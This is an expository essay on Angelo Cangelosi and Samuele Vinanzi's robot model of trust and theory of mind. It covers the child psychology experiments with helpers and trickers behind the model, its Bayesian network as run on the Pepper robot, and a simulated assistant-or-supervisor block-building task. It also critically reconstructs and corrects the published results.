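# Angelo Cangelosi and Samuele Vinanzi's robot model of trust and theory of mind

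## The question, and the experiment with children behind it

Angelo Cangelosi and Samuele Vinanzi are robotics researchers who, with several colleagues, built a model that lets a robot judge which people give it reliable advice. Their work belongs to human–robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate and work together. Trust is a large subject in that field because it affects how willing people are to accept a robot's information and cooperate with it. Most of the research therefore asks when people trust robots and how a robot's design or behaviour could raise that trust, but Cangelosi and Vinanzi ask when a robot should trust a person.

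In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) illustrate the point with a person and a robot moving furniture around a house. The person has to judge whether the robot can do its share, but people fail too, so the robot has to judge the person in the same way and change the plan if it decides the person can't. They add that the stakes would be higher in robot-assisted surgery. Researchers in the field call the one who relies on another the trustor and the one relied on the trustee. Here the robot is the trustor and the human is the trustee.

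Cangelosi works at the University of Manchester, and Vinanzi was a postgraduate student when the 2019 paper came out. Cangelosi and Massimiliano Patacchiola published a first version of the model in 2016. In his thesis, *A developmental model of trust in humanoid robots*, Patacchiola (2018) describes two tasks for anyone concerned with trust and machines: building robots that people find trustworthy, and building robots that can tell reliable informants from unreliable ones. In all this work, an informant is a person who advises a child or a robot where to find something. Vinanzi and Antonio Chella then joined Patacchiola and Cangelosi to put an extended model on a humanoid robot. In *The collaborative mind*, Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick (2021) combined trust with the reading of a partner's intentions.

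### Trust, distrust and other minds

The definition of trust comes from management research. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described trust as one party's willingness to rely on the actions of another party whom it does not control. The absence of control matters because a robot that could see for itself where an object was would not need to trust anyone's word about it. "Willingness" is a slightly awkward word for a machine, and in practice the robot in the model counts as trusting an informant if it searches where the informant points.

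Distrust is more than a lack of trust. Vinanzi and colleagues follow the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who held that to distrust someone is to believe that the person has a commitment and is unreliable in meeting it. A traveller may well distrust the neighbour who promised to water her plants last time and forgot, but not a stranger who never agreed to water them. Hawley also held that inanimate objects can be reliable but never trustworthy. The robot's designers reply that humanoid robots are an exception, since they communicate and interact with people. That dispute matters less here than in most research on robots and trust, because here the robot is judging a human.

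Theory of mind is the ability to attribute to others beliefs, desires and intentions that may differ from one's own. *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes how children acquire it gradually, understanding simple desires first and false beliefs later. This ability helps people decide whether to trust an informant. Someone who points to an empty box may be lying or may simply be wrong, and an observer can tell which only by estimating what that person believed.

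Cangelosi works in developmental robotics, which bases the design of robots' abilities on how children acquire theirs. He wrote a textbook on the field with Matthew Schlesinger in 2015. The 2019 model therefore draws on two accounts of how children come to trust. One is the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's stage of "trust versus mistrust", in which infants up to about two learn from the quality of their care whether the world is dependable. Following this idea, the robot's attitude to strangers depends on how other people have treated it before.

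### Helpers and trickers

Kimberly Vanderbilt, David Liu and Gail Heyman, psychologists at the University of California, San Diego, published *The Development of Distrust* in 2011. Their first experiment tested ninety preschool children, thirty each aged three, four and five. The children watched videos in which an adult tried to find a sticker in one of two boxes while a second adult gave advice. The adviser was either a helper, who was always correct, or a tricker, who always pointed to the wrong box. Then the adviser from the video advised the child, who had to choose a box. The psychologists also asked the children questions to find out what they thought of the advisers. The robot version has six video demonstrations for each adviser, a number its designers took from this experiment.

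Three-year-olds trusted 94% of the helpers and 91% of the trickers, according to New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011), a think tank's account of the study. Older children were more wary of both. Four-year-olds trusted the helper 68% of the time and five-year-olds 60%. With only two boxes, a child who ignored the advice and guessed would have picked the helper's box half the time, so the five-year-olds showed little trust in helpers. But unlike the younger children, they used what they had seen in the videos and discounted the trickers' advice in their own game.

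The four-year-olds could say which adults told the truth and which lied, but they often took the liar's advice anyway. Vinanzi and colleagues omit this detail when they write that only the five-year-olds could tell helpers from trickers, and the omission matters for their robot model. The model has a mature setting, which stands for a child with a developed theory of mind, and an immature one, in which the robot fails to recognise deception at all. The immature setting represents a three-year-old fairly well, but not a child who recognises the liar and still follows her advice.

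The sticker game also differs somewhat from moving furniture. Someone moving a sofa needs to know whether a partner is able to do the job. In the game, every informant knows where the sticker is, and the only doubt is whether the advice is honest.

### Does theory of mind produce selective trust?

Vanderbilt and her colleagues also gave the children a scale of theory-of-mind tasks. Patacchiola and Cangelosi quote a correlation of r = .339 between those scores and selective trust, the tendency to follow good informants and not bad ones. That is a moderate correlation (0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one). Its square, about 11%, is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Vinanzi and colleagues, citing different research, call the link between theory of mind and judging trustworthiness strong, which is more than this figure supports.

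Age is a bigger difficulty, because children improve at almost everything between three and five, and any two improving abilities will correlate in a group that spans those years. Theory of mind rises steeply over the period. In the standard test, the false-belief task, a child opens a sticking-plaster box, finds a toy horse inside, and has to say what someone who has never looked in the box thinks it contains. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children go from below chance to above chance on such tasks during the preschool years. In *The medium helps the message*, a later study of a different kind of trust, three-year-olds succeeded on 34% of false-belief tasks, four-year-olds on 57.4% and five-year-olds on 83.8%.

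So we would expect this correlation if theory of mind caused selective trust, but also if growing up caused both. Several later studies have controlled for age statistically, which removes part of the problem.

The most informative of these is by Brosseau-Liard, Penney and Poulin-Dubois (2015), in *Theory of mind selectively predicts preschoolers’ knowledge-based selective word learning*. They tested 65 children between 43 and 58 months old. In one task, two puppets named a toy car, a spoon and a toy cat, one puppet always correctly and the other always wrongly. The puppets then gave competing made-up names to unfamiliar objects, and the child chose which name to believe. In a parallel task, the puppets differed in strength, with one able to lift a box while the other tried and failed. They reasoned that past accuracy is a sign of knowledge, so children with better theory of mind should rely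 on it more. Strength is not a sign of knowledge, so theory of mind should make no difference in the second task.

The results came out that way. With age held constant, theory of mind predicted trust in the accurate puppet (β = .243, p = .043) and had no relation to trust in the strong one (β = −.005). The coefficient β is the change in one measure, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in the other. Age had a slightly larger effect (β = .289), and the two together explained 11.2% of the differences between children. The result for accuracy only just passes the usual threshold of p = .05. The comparison with strength is also less clear than intended, because the children as a group showed no preference for the strong puppet, and the order of the tasks changed how often they sided with it. The inaccurate puppet was only bad at naming things, and nobody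 in the experiment was trying to deceive anyone, as a tricker does.

Other results are mixed. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues review earlier work in which three- and four-year-olds who did badly on false-belief tasks could still keep track of which informant was accurate, although studies using several tasks tended to find a link between the two abilities. *Do I know what they know?* (2023) reports two experiments that tried to replicate the link. The first found no link. In the second, selective learning was related to children's reasoning about beliefs, and the relation held when the researchers combined the two samples. *The medium helps the message* reports no relation between false-belief scores and children's preference for more fluent statements (r = .10, p = .41), but this result counts less against a link because fluency, like strength, is a poor guide to what a speaker knows.

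Evidence from younger children weakens the idea that theory of mind appears at five and makes selective trust possible. *Selective social learning in infancy* reports that, among 77 eighteen-month-olds, those who passed a task about what another person knows learned less from an unreliable speaker. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, separated skills that the sticker game combines. Three-year-olds already preferred the word of a kind informant to that of a mean one. Children did not understand until four that what a known liar says is false. The ability to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive also began around four, and it improved through the fifth and sixth years.

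Weak self-control would explain the four-year-olds' behaviour fairly well, since they could know that the adult lies and still be unable to stop themselves from following her advice. To reject a tricker's advice, a child has to resist the box the adult has just indicated and go to the other one. Psychologists call such abilities executive function. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes found a moderate association between these abilities and false-belief understanding across 102 studies and 9,994 children.

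Two sets of experiments count against that as the full explanation, at least for younger children. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, three-year-olds either heard an adult say that a sticker was somewhere it was not, or watched her put an arrow there. All of them searched in the wrong place at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to search in the opposite place, while those who heard the false claim went on believing it. Both groups had to make the same reversal, so a general inability to do the opposite of a cue cannot explain why the second group failed. In five studies with 212 children, Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt (2013), in *Young children's trust in overtly misleading advice*, also found that three-year-olds failed to reject advice from a person they knew to be deceptive, but did better when the misleading cue was mechanical.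 Young children seem to have particular trouble disbelieving people, which may be due to how they understand minds or to a habit of deferring to what adults tell them. The robot model has no equivalent of such a habit.

A child's distrust of others also doesn't line up neatly with the child's own capacity to deceive, though one would expect both to draw on the same insight into false beliefs. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* calls the evidence that they develop together sparse, and found distrust without deception in the children it studied. Researchers agree more about how selective trust develops than about what causes it. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children’s selective trust* combined 51 studies in three meta-analyses and found that children aged three to six have a medium-to-large preference for knowledgeable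 informants, which is stronger at four than at three. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* still treats the mechanism behind selective trust as an open question.

On balance, theory of mind probably contributes to selective trust, but its measured contribution is modest, and none of these studies shows that it is the cause. To show that, researchers would have to train theory of mind in some children and see whether they became better at rejecting trickers.

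### Belief and action as a network

Patacchiola and Cangelosi used a Bayesian network to turn psychologists' descriptions into the numbers a robot needs. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, which a program can use to infer unknown values from observed ones. Patacchiola connects this choice with the "theory-theory", the proposal that children understand other minds by forming something like a scientific theory of them, with causes and effects.

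The smallest useful network for the sticker game has two variables. One is the informant's belief about where the sticker is, position *a* or position *b*. The other is the informant's action, pointing to *a* or to *b*. An arrow runs from belief to action, because what people believe affects what they do, and a table gives the strength of the connection. With invented figures, and a small allowance for slips, the tables for a helper and a tricker might look like this:

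| Informant believes the sticker is in | Helper points to *a* | Helper points to *b* | Tricker points to *a* | Tricker points to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The robot sees the action and wants to know the belief, so it has to reason against the direction of the arrow. Bayes' rule does this. Suppose that before any advice the two positions are equally likely, and that a helper then points to *a*. The probability that she believes the sticker is in *a* is

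(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

For a tricker who makes the same gesture, the calculation is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1,

which leaves a probability of 0.9 that she believes it is in *b*. If the informant has seen where the sticker went, the robot should search *a* on the helper's advice and *b* on the tricker's.

A consistent liar is therefore as useful as an honest person to anyone who knows her habits. Someone who points at random is useless, because her table has 0.5 in every cell and her advice leaves the robot at 0.5, where it started. This comes close to Hawley's distinction between not trusting someone and distrusting them. The robot has no grounds to trust the random pointer, but it has grounds to distrust the tricker, and only distrust gives it a reason to look in the other box. The robot has to estimate a table for each person from a handful of games,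 and the quality of the estimate depends on what it records when the advice turns out to be wrong.

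## How the robot decides whom to trust, and the test on Pepper

The network that Patacchiola and Cangelosi published in 2016 has four variables. The informant's belief and her advice are also in the small network above. The new variables are the robot's own belief and its action, which is to search one place or the other. New arrows run to the robot's action from the informant's advice and from the robot's own belief. The robot keeps a separate copy of the network for each person it knows, with the same arrows but different probabilities.

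They adapted the design from Butterfield and colleagues, who used linked probabilities in 2009 to model some aspects of theory of mind. The links in that model had no direction, so it could not represent a belief as the cause of an action. Butterfield's group also assumed that agents never deceive each other. Patacchiola accepts this assumption for agents that cooperate but not for judging whom to trust, because a liar's actions do not match her beliefs. In his version the links have a direction, and the model infers an informant's belief from her past behaviour.

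The 2016 work was a computer simulation of two children, one with a mature theory of mind and one with an immature one. Each child dealt with a helper and a tricker, which made four networks, and each network learned from only six games.

### What the robot learns from six games

The robot stores each game as an episode, which records where the sticker was and what the informant advised. If the advice was correct, the robot records that the informant believed what she said. If the advice was wrong, the robot in the mature setting records that she believed the opposite of what she said. In the immature setting, it records the wrong belief, and because there are only two places, this means it records that she believed what she said.

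After six games the program turns the episodes into probabilities by counting. If someone has chosen *a* on N_a occasions and *b* on N_b, the estimated probability of *a* is N_a / (N_a + N_b). This works badly with very little data, because anything that has not happened yet gets a probability of zero. Patacchiola therefore starts every count at one, a common remedy. He writes that this does not significantly change the results. A smaller starting count would lead to the same choices, but it would change the published probabilities considerably.

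Neither he nor Vinanzi and colleagues show how they calculated those probabilities, so the calculation below is a reconstruction. It reproduces every value in their tables.

Suppose a helper gives correct advice three times for each place. In the three games with the sticker in *a*, she says *a*, and the robot's stored belief and action are also *a*. With the extra one, the count for searching *a* in that situation is four and the count for searching *b* is one, so the probability of searching *a* is 4/5. The robot has never had a game in which it believed *b* while this helper said *a*. Both counts there are still one, which gives 1/2. When the helper next says *a*, the robot has not seen the sticker and has no opinion of its own, so the network averages the two cases:

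(0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65.

A tricker says *a* when the sticker is in *b*. The mature robot stores *b* as its belief and as its action, so the probability of searching *a* in that situation is 1/5. The other combination, in which she says *a* and the sticker really is there, has never come up and again gives 1/2. The result for the same advice is

(0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35.

The robot then searches the more probable place. It follows the helper every time, not 65% of the time, and always searches the place the tricker didn't suggest. More games with a perfect helper would raise her 65% only a little, because the combination that never occurs stays at 50%, so the average can't go above 75%.

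Oddly, the arrows let advice change what the robot does without changing what it believes. In the published results, the robot looks where the helper pointed, but its belief about the sticker stays at 0.5 for each place after it hears her. This fits the definition of trust as a willingness to rely on someone's actions, though people who trust a helper would normally believe her as well.

### The three phases with Pepper

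Vinanzi wrote the program that put the model on Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot. An informant sat across a table from the robot, with a sticker and a printed mat that marked the two places. She had instructions to act throughout as either a helper or a tricker.

In the familiarisation phase, Pepper took pictures of the informant's face so that it could recognise her later. She put the sticker on one of the two places, and Pepper asked her where it was. It trusted her blindly, looked where she pointed and stored an episode. Each informant did this six times, with the sticker three times in each place. The children had watched trickers mislead other adults, but Pepper was misled itself. Although Pepper looked where the tricker pointed, the mature robot must store the action it should have taken, because the published values cannot be reproduced otherwise.

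In the decision phase, Pepper recognised the informant, retrieved her network and asked for advice again. If the informant was a stranger, it built a new network from its memories of other people. It entered the advice in the network and searched the more probable place. In one sequence of pictures from Vinanzi and colleagues, Pepper finds the sticker on the opposite side from where the tricker pointed and tells her, "I was right not to trust you". Each new game updated the network, so if an informant started behaving differently, the robot's choices would eventually change.

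The belief-estimation phase stands in for the questions that the psychologists asked the children about the advisers. Here Pepper can see the sticker. If it is in *a*, the program enters *a* as both the robot's belief and its action, and works backwards to what the informant would have advised. With a helper, the robot's action has a probability of 0.8 if she says *a* and 0.5 if she says *b*, so the probability that she would say *a* is

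0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62.

With a tricker the two figures are swapped and the answer is 0.38, so Pepper expects her to point to the empty place. One more step back gives the informant's belief. A helper believes *a* with probability 0.8 if she says *a* and 0.2 if she says *b*, so the overall probability that she believes *a* is 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.57. The tricker's figure is also 0.57, because she is more likely to say *b* but probably believes the opposite of what she says.

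Vinanzi and colleagues report these results for the four combinations of setting and informant:

| Setting and informant | Robot searches where she points | She believes her own advice | She would point to the sticker | She believes the sticker is where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature, helper | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Mature, tricker | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Immature, helper | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
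| Immature, tricker | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The 2016 simulation had already produced all these values, and the test on Pepper could hardly have produced different ones. If helpers are always right, trickers are always wrong and everyone plays six evenly divided games, the counts are known in advance. The demonstration therefore shows that the model can run on a robot that has to recognise faces, take spoken advice and spot a sticker, but it adds no new test of the theory. It is also hard to judge as engineering, because the paper does not report how many people took part or how often Pepper misheard them or mistook one for another.

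In their abstract, the researchers write that the robot achieved "the same results obtained by children". The broad pattern is the same, since the mature robot tells helpers from trickers and the immature one follows both. But the results differ in detail, because the mature robot always follows a helper, whereas the children trusted helpers less with age. The model would not produce that decline because its mature and immature settings treat helpers identically.

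The 2019 text also misstates the mature robot's estimate of a tricker's belief. When the sticker is in *a*, the text has the robot estimate that the tricker probably believes it is in *b*, but the table in the same paper gives 0.57 for *a*. Patacchiola's account of the simulation agrees with the table, as does a picture in which Pepper tells a tricker, "I believe you think the sticker is on the left", and predicts that she would point right. The text then treats the immature robot's estimate of the tricker's belief as a failure, although it is correct and identical to the mature robot's. The immature robot is wrong only about where the tricker will point.

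### Does the robot have a theory of mind?

Vinanzi and colleagues describe their program as a single model of trust and theory of mind, and they present the immature robot's failure as consistent with the psychologists' conclusion that children need theory of mind to trust the right people. But the experimenter makes the robot mature or immature in advance, and an immature robot never matures, however often people trick it. Patacchiola acknowledges that he built the bias into the immature setting and that explaining its origin is beyond the scope of his work. Because the immature robot fails only as a result of being designed to misrecord deception, its failure can illustrate the psychologists' theory but can't be evidence for it.

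The role of the informant's belief is a more serious problem. In the small network with two variables, the robot would work out where the informant believed the object was and search there. In the larger network, her belief affects the robot's action only through her advice, so once the robot has heard the advice, knowing more about her belief cannot change what it does. Deleting the belief variable would not change Pepper's choice in any game.

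This makes the immature setting puzzling, because its stated fault is that the robot attaches the wrong belief to a tricker's advice. If the robot mislabelled only that belief and still recorded where the sticker really was, the probability of searching where she pointed would remain 0.35, and the immature robot would reject her advice just as the mature one does. The published figure is 0.65, which fits if the program stores a tricker's episodes exactly like a helper's, as though the sticker had been where she said. The choice would also come out at 0.65 if the robot stored the sticker's true place as its belief and the place it searched as its action, but then the probability that the tricker would point to the sticker would be 0.71, not the published 0.62.

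If this reconstruction is right, the immature robot's main problem is that it fails to register that a liar's advice was wrong, rather than that it misreads her mind. Checking the program's public source code could settle the question. Some young children may have the same difficulty. *Developmental shifts in the use of accuracy and calibration* (2026), which compared children's responses with a computational model of learning from testimony, reports only limited evidence that three-year-olds track informants' accuracy. But a child with that difficulty would trust liars regardless of how well she understood other minds.

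Since the informant's belief does no work in the choice, a much simpler robot should choose equally well. Imagine one that keeps a tally of each person's right and wrong advice, follows anyone who has been right more often than wrong, and does the opposite of what the others advise. In Pepper's test it would make every choice that the mature robot makes. The two would also agree about less consistent people, as long as the games are evenly divided between the two places. If an informant has given *h* correct and *t* wrong pieces of advice for each place, the network's probability of searching where she points is

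½ × [(*h* + 1)/(*h* + 2) + 1/(*t* + 2)],

and this is above one half exactly when *h* is greater than *t*. Vinanzi and colleagues themselves write that the robot's attitude to a person reverses when her bad advice comes to outnumber her good advice, or the other way round.

Patacchiola proposes testing the model on informants who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because people who are always one or the other are extremely rare. Such a test would be more realistic, but by this formula it would not distinguish the network from a tally. He grants that a simpler model could in principle give the same results, but argues that a model of trust should also represent the complexity of the brain processes behind it. That argument may favour another architecture in his thesis, which he modelled on the brain's reward system, but it gives little support to a network of four variables.

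A tally may be a reasonable model of a child. In *Developmental shifts in the use of accuracy and calibration*, the model that best matched four-year-olds used informants' past accuracy but not how well their confidence reflected what they knew. Adults' judgments fitted a model that used both. However, Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022) argue in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust* that young children judge informants through a causal understanding of how knowledge relates to action. If they are right, children use a kind of reasoning that neither a tally nor Pepper's way of choosing a box captures.

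The best reply in the robot's defense is that its network, besides choosing a box, estimates what an informant believes and what she will say next. A robot working beside someone could use both estimates to plan its actions. When a tricker says *a*, the mature robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to her believing *b*. A tally could predict her advice with one extra rule, that people who have always been wrong will be wrong again, but it doesn't represent her belief. Attributing beliefs to others is part of theory of mind, so the robot has a little of it.

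When Pepper can see the sticker, it estimates the probability that the informant knows where it is at 0.57 in all four conditions. That is barely above chance, even though every informant had put the sticker down herself. No arrow runs from the sticker's position to her belief, so the program has to infer her belief from a guess about her advice. The program also has no variable for what she has seen.

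That gap undermines a claim in the 2019 paper. Vinanzi and colleagues write that estimating the informant's belief lets the robot tell trickery from an honest mistake. But the mature setting records all wrong advice as deception. If an informant sincerely but wrongly thinks the sticker is in *a*, the robot records her as having known it was in *b* and lied. The immature setting would get her belief right, but only by accident. The problem could not arise in Pepper's test because the informants always knew where the sticker was.

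In 2012 Shafto, Eaves and colleagues described an earlier model that distinguishes error from deceit. Its learner estimates separately how much an informant knows and how helpful she is, so wrong advice can count against either. The model reproduces children's use of an informant's past accuracy, their reliance on agreement among several informants and their distrust of people with bad intentions. It explains the change between the ages of three and four by a shift in how helpful children assume other people are. Eaves later applied this kind of model to findings from a much wider range of ages and found that children's reasoning about informants' intentions clearly developed, but their reasoning about what informants know did not change appreciably. This gives some support to the robot model, whose two settings also differ in how they treat deceit. But Pepper, unlike the learner in the earlier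 model, cannot attribute bad advice to an informant's ignorance.

A mistaken tricker would expose the difference. Suppose she wrongly believes the sticker is in *a* and points to *b* to mislead Pepper. The sticker is actually in *b*, so a robot that took her mistake into account should follow her advice. A programmer could enter her belief in Pepper's network, and the network would correctly predict that she would point to *b*. But the entry would not affect Pepper's choice, and the robot would look in *a*.

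## Simulations of meeting strangers and of building with a partner

When Pepper met a stranger, it had no past games with her to count, so it had to build its network for her from memories of other people. This use of episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, is Vinanzi and colleagues' main addition to Patacchiola's network.

### A first impression from old episodes

The researchers wanted the memories to behave a little like human ones. Old episodes should fade, and a surprise, such as a lie from someone who had always been honest, should be harder to forget than an ordinary game. When a stranger sits down, the program therefore gives every stored episode *e* an importance score:

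*v* = | −log₂ P(*e*) − *H* | / (Δ*t* + 1)

P(*e*) is the probability of an episode like *e* in the record of the person it came from, and −log₂ P(*e*) is its information in bits, which is higher for rarer episodes. *H* is the entropy of that record, which is the average information of its episodes. Δ*t* is the time since the episode. A recent episode that is unusual for the person should therefore score highest.

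The program then discards any episode with a score of 0.005 or less. It keeps one copy of each episode scoring up to 0.3, two copies of those scoring up to 0.6 and three copies of the rest. From this pool it draws five episodes by a form of weighted random sampling and adds a mirror image of each. For example, it pairs truthful advice about place *a* with truthful advice about place *b*. Without the mirror images, a run of stickers on one side could bias the robot towards that side. The ten episodes become the stranger's record, and the program builds her network from them in the usual way.

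Vinanzi and colleagues chose ten because a smaller number would make the robot gullible and a larger one would make it stubborn. They also report that the average entropy of the resulting networks had a local minimum at ten, but this is a weak reason because the entropy varied by only about 1% across the sizes they tried.

*H* is a sum over the episodes in a person's record, but it isn't clear whether ten episodes of the same kind count once or ten times. For example, an informant might tell the truth three times about *a* and twice about *b*, then lie once about *b*. If each kind counts once, as is normal for entropy, *H* is 1.46 bits. The formula's numerator is then 1.13 for the lie and at most 0.46 for the truthful games, so the lie stands out, as intended. If every episode counts, *H* is 2.99 bits and the numerator is 0.40 for the lie and at least 1.40 for the truthful games, so the robot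 would remember the lie least.

Counting kinds of episode also causes a problem when a helper plays six games, three for each place. Her record then has two kinds of episode that carry 1 bit each, and its entropy is also 1 bit, so each episode scores zero and the robot forgets her completely. A robot that had met only such helpers would have nothing to form an impression from. Yet the published results include a robot that had met only helpers and did form one, so either the program calculated something else or the simulated games weren't evenly divided.

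### Eight informants, then a stranger

To test the memory system, the researchers had a simulated robot in the mature setting meet eight informants, then generated 100 networks for strangers. They did this for five mixtures of helpers and trickers, wiping the robot's memory each time.

They scored each network with a trust factor, *T*. For a hypothetical sticker in *a*, the program calculates the probability *p* that the informant would point to *a*, then rescales it to run from −1 for a complete tricker to +1 for a complete helper. They took the lowest and highest possible values of *p* to be 0.25 and 0.75, so *T* = 4*p* − 2.

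| Helpers among the eight informants | Mean trust factor for a stranger | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.526 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.191 | 0.227 |
| 4 | −0.007 | 0.191 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.188 |
| 0 | −0.526 | 0 |

The first value follows from the counting rule that reproduces Pepper's results. A robot that has met only helpers can draw only truthful episodes, so the stranger's record has five for each place. When the sticker is in *a*, the probability that the robot searches there is 6/7 if she says *a* and 1/2 if she says *b*, a combination that has never come up. Therefore

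*p* = (6/7) / (6/7 + 1/2) = 12/19 = 0.632,

and *T* = 4 × 12/19 − 2 = 10/19 = 0.526. There is no spread because every draw gives the same record.

The values in between are also easy to explain. With five draws, a stranger's network can have only six trust factors: ±0.526, ±0.222 and ±0.065. If the robot ignored surprise and age and drew five of its memories at random, the mean trust factor would be 0.22 (standard deviation 0.20) after six helpers and two trickers, −0.22 after two helpers and six trickers, and zero (standard deviation 0.19) after an even mixture. The published figures differ from these by amounts that chance could easily produce in 100 networks.

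The importance formula had no visible effect on the results, because every informant in the simulation was entirely consistent and so never betrayed the robot. The simulation shows that the robot's first impressions follow the share of good advice it received in the past. Testing the formula would require an informant who is reliable at first and then misleads the robot, and a comparison with a robot that draws its memories at random.

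The trust factor also has a small flaw. By the same counting rule, *p* can't exceed 2/3 however many truthful episodes there are, so *T* can't exceed 0.67. The figure of 0.75 is the limit of a different quantity, the probability that the robot searches where a helper points. This makes little practical difference because only the sign of *T* affects what the robot does. A robot that has met only trickers begins its record of a stranger with ten lies, so she has to give more than ten pieces of good advice before it follows her.

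Vinanzi and colleagues write that this behaviour "mimics exactly" Erikson's stage of trust versus mistrust. The two are alike only in that bad treatment leads to wariness. They did not compare the robot with data on infants, and a sequence of strangers giving advice about stickers is a poor substitute for dependence on a parent for food and comfort.

The ages also don't match, because Erikson was describing infants and the simulated robot had the mature setting, which stands for a child of about five. The immature setting is the closest to an infant's age, but it seems to store a tricker's games in the same way as a helper's. A robot with that setting would be as trusting after eight trickers as after eight helpers, so it could not learn mistrust.

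### Reading a partner's goal

In the sticker game, the robot only has to choose between two places. To help someone build something, it also has to work out in time what she is trying to build. The researchers call this intention reading, which they define as inferring a person's goal from physical cues such as posture and gaze.

In *Mindreading for Robots*, Vinanzi, Goerick and Cangelosi (2019) had iCub, a humanoid robot, predict a person's goal while she built with blocks alongside it. The system grouped her postures and used a hidden semi-Markov chain, a statistical model of sequences, to make the prediction. *The Role of Social Cues for Goal Disambiguation in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2020) describes a later system that ran on a robotic arm, combined several kinds of cue and predicted the goal with a Bayesian network. The 2021 architecture added trust to this second system.

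A neural network first finds the person's joints in each camera image, and the program adjusts their positions so that her size and place in the picture don't matter. A second network estimates the direction of her head, which the program uses as a substitute for her gaze. The program groups similar postures into clusters and then divides each cluster by head direction, so it can distinguish two similar reaching movements by where the person is facing.

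The program represents an action as the sequence of clusters that the person passes through. It leaves out repeats, so a slow reach and a quick one give the same sequence. The person demonstrates each goal once, and a Bayesian network learns which sequences belong to which goal. At the start of a new game all the goals are equally likely, and every new cluster changes the probabilities. As soon as one goal's probability passes 0.5, the robot acts on it. Vinanzi and colleagues considered a higher threshold but judged that the robot's help might then come too late to be useful.

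The game in the 2021 study uses four blocks, with blue and orange on one side of a table and red and green on the other. The person has to put all four in a line, taking them from alternate sides. She has four choices for the first block, two for the second and only one for each of the last two, so there are eight valid orders. After the first block, two orders remain, and if they are equally likely, neither has a probability above 0.5. The second block determines which order she is building, so a robot that read her movements perfectly would know the goal as she reached for that block and could hand her the other two.

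In the earlier trials, a physical industrial robot arm called Sawyer succeeded about 80% of the time. The person in those trials always worked towards a valid line.

### Assistant or supervisor

The 2021 study examined what happens when the person makes mistakes. The robot judges her with the same four-variable network as before, but the two values now stand for a correct and an incorrect goal instead of two places. The robot estimates whether she knows how to build a valid line and whether she will do so.

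If the robot trusts its partner, it works as her assistant. It hands her the blocks it expects her to want, judges the finished line, and raises or lowers its trust according to the result. If it distrusts her, it becomes a supervisor and inspects the blocks she has placed. When two neighbouring blocks come from the same side, it lowers its trust, explains the mistake and takes over the building. When the blocks are in order, it keeps helping her and judges the finished line, which gives her a chance to regain its trust.

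The COVID-19 lockdown kept the researchers out of their laboratory, so they tested the system with a virtual robot and seven simulated partners. Each partner played 100 games. For partners whose successes and failures came in random order, the researchers repeated the 100 games with ten different orders, or twenty for the partner who succeeded half the time. They compared the system with the older one, which reads intentions but never corrects anyone. A game counted as a success if the finished line was valid, even if the robot had misread the goal.

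| Simulated partner | Success without trust | Success with trust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Succeeds 50 times, then fails 50 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fails 50 times, then succeeds 50 times | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Succeeds 50% of the time, in random order | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Succeeds 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
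| Succeeds 80% of the time, distrusted at first | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The table corrects three errors in the published text. The text gives the 80% partner's success without trust as 0.5, the 20% partner's gain as 75 and the last partner's gain as 0.1. With the corrections, the average gain is 0.337, which agrees with the 0.33 that Vinanzi and colleagues report.

They define the robot's opinion of a partner as good games minus bad games, divided by the total. The robot starts with four good games on record, so its opinion should start at 1, but they report 0.4. That is the 2019 trust factor for four truthful episodes, so they may have plotted the older measure. Both measures change sign at the same point, so using the older one wouldn't change when the robot changes its mind.

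The robot should need five failures before it distrusts a partner, because it has four good games on record and still trusts her when good games and failures are equal. With a partner who always fails, it should therefore end with 95 successes in 100, not the published 97. The difference is too small to matter, and the robot clearly learns quickly that this partner can't do the task.

The robot does badly with the partner who turns bad halfway. By the fiftieth game she has 54 good games on record, and fifty failures in a row aren't enough to outweigh them. The robot keeps trusting her to the end and corrects nothing, because its counting rule gives the oldest game the same weight as the latest. Oddly, it discounts old memories when it meets a stranger but not when it judges someone it knows. If it counted only the last ten games, it would have started to supervise her after six failures.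 Such a partner is plausible, since Vinanzi and colleagues mention injury and fatigue as reasons someone might fail for a time.

### What the gain measures

The average gain of 0.33 depends heavily on the researchers' choice of simulated partners. Five of the seven fail at least half the time. If all the partners had succeeded 80% of the time, the gain would have been close to zero. Vinanzi and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they conclude that trust helps more with less skilled partners.

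A more serious problem is that the score does not penalize needless distrust. For the partner who fails fifty times and then succeeds fifty times, the score is 0.97, even though the robot supervises her through nearly all of her successful games. A real person might well find this irritating, and a supervising robot might also be slower, but the score doesn't account for either effect.

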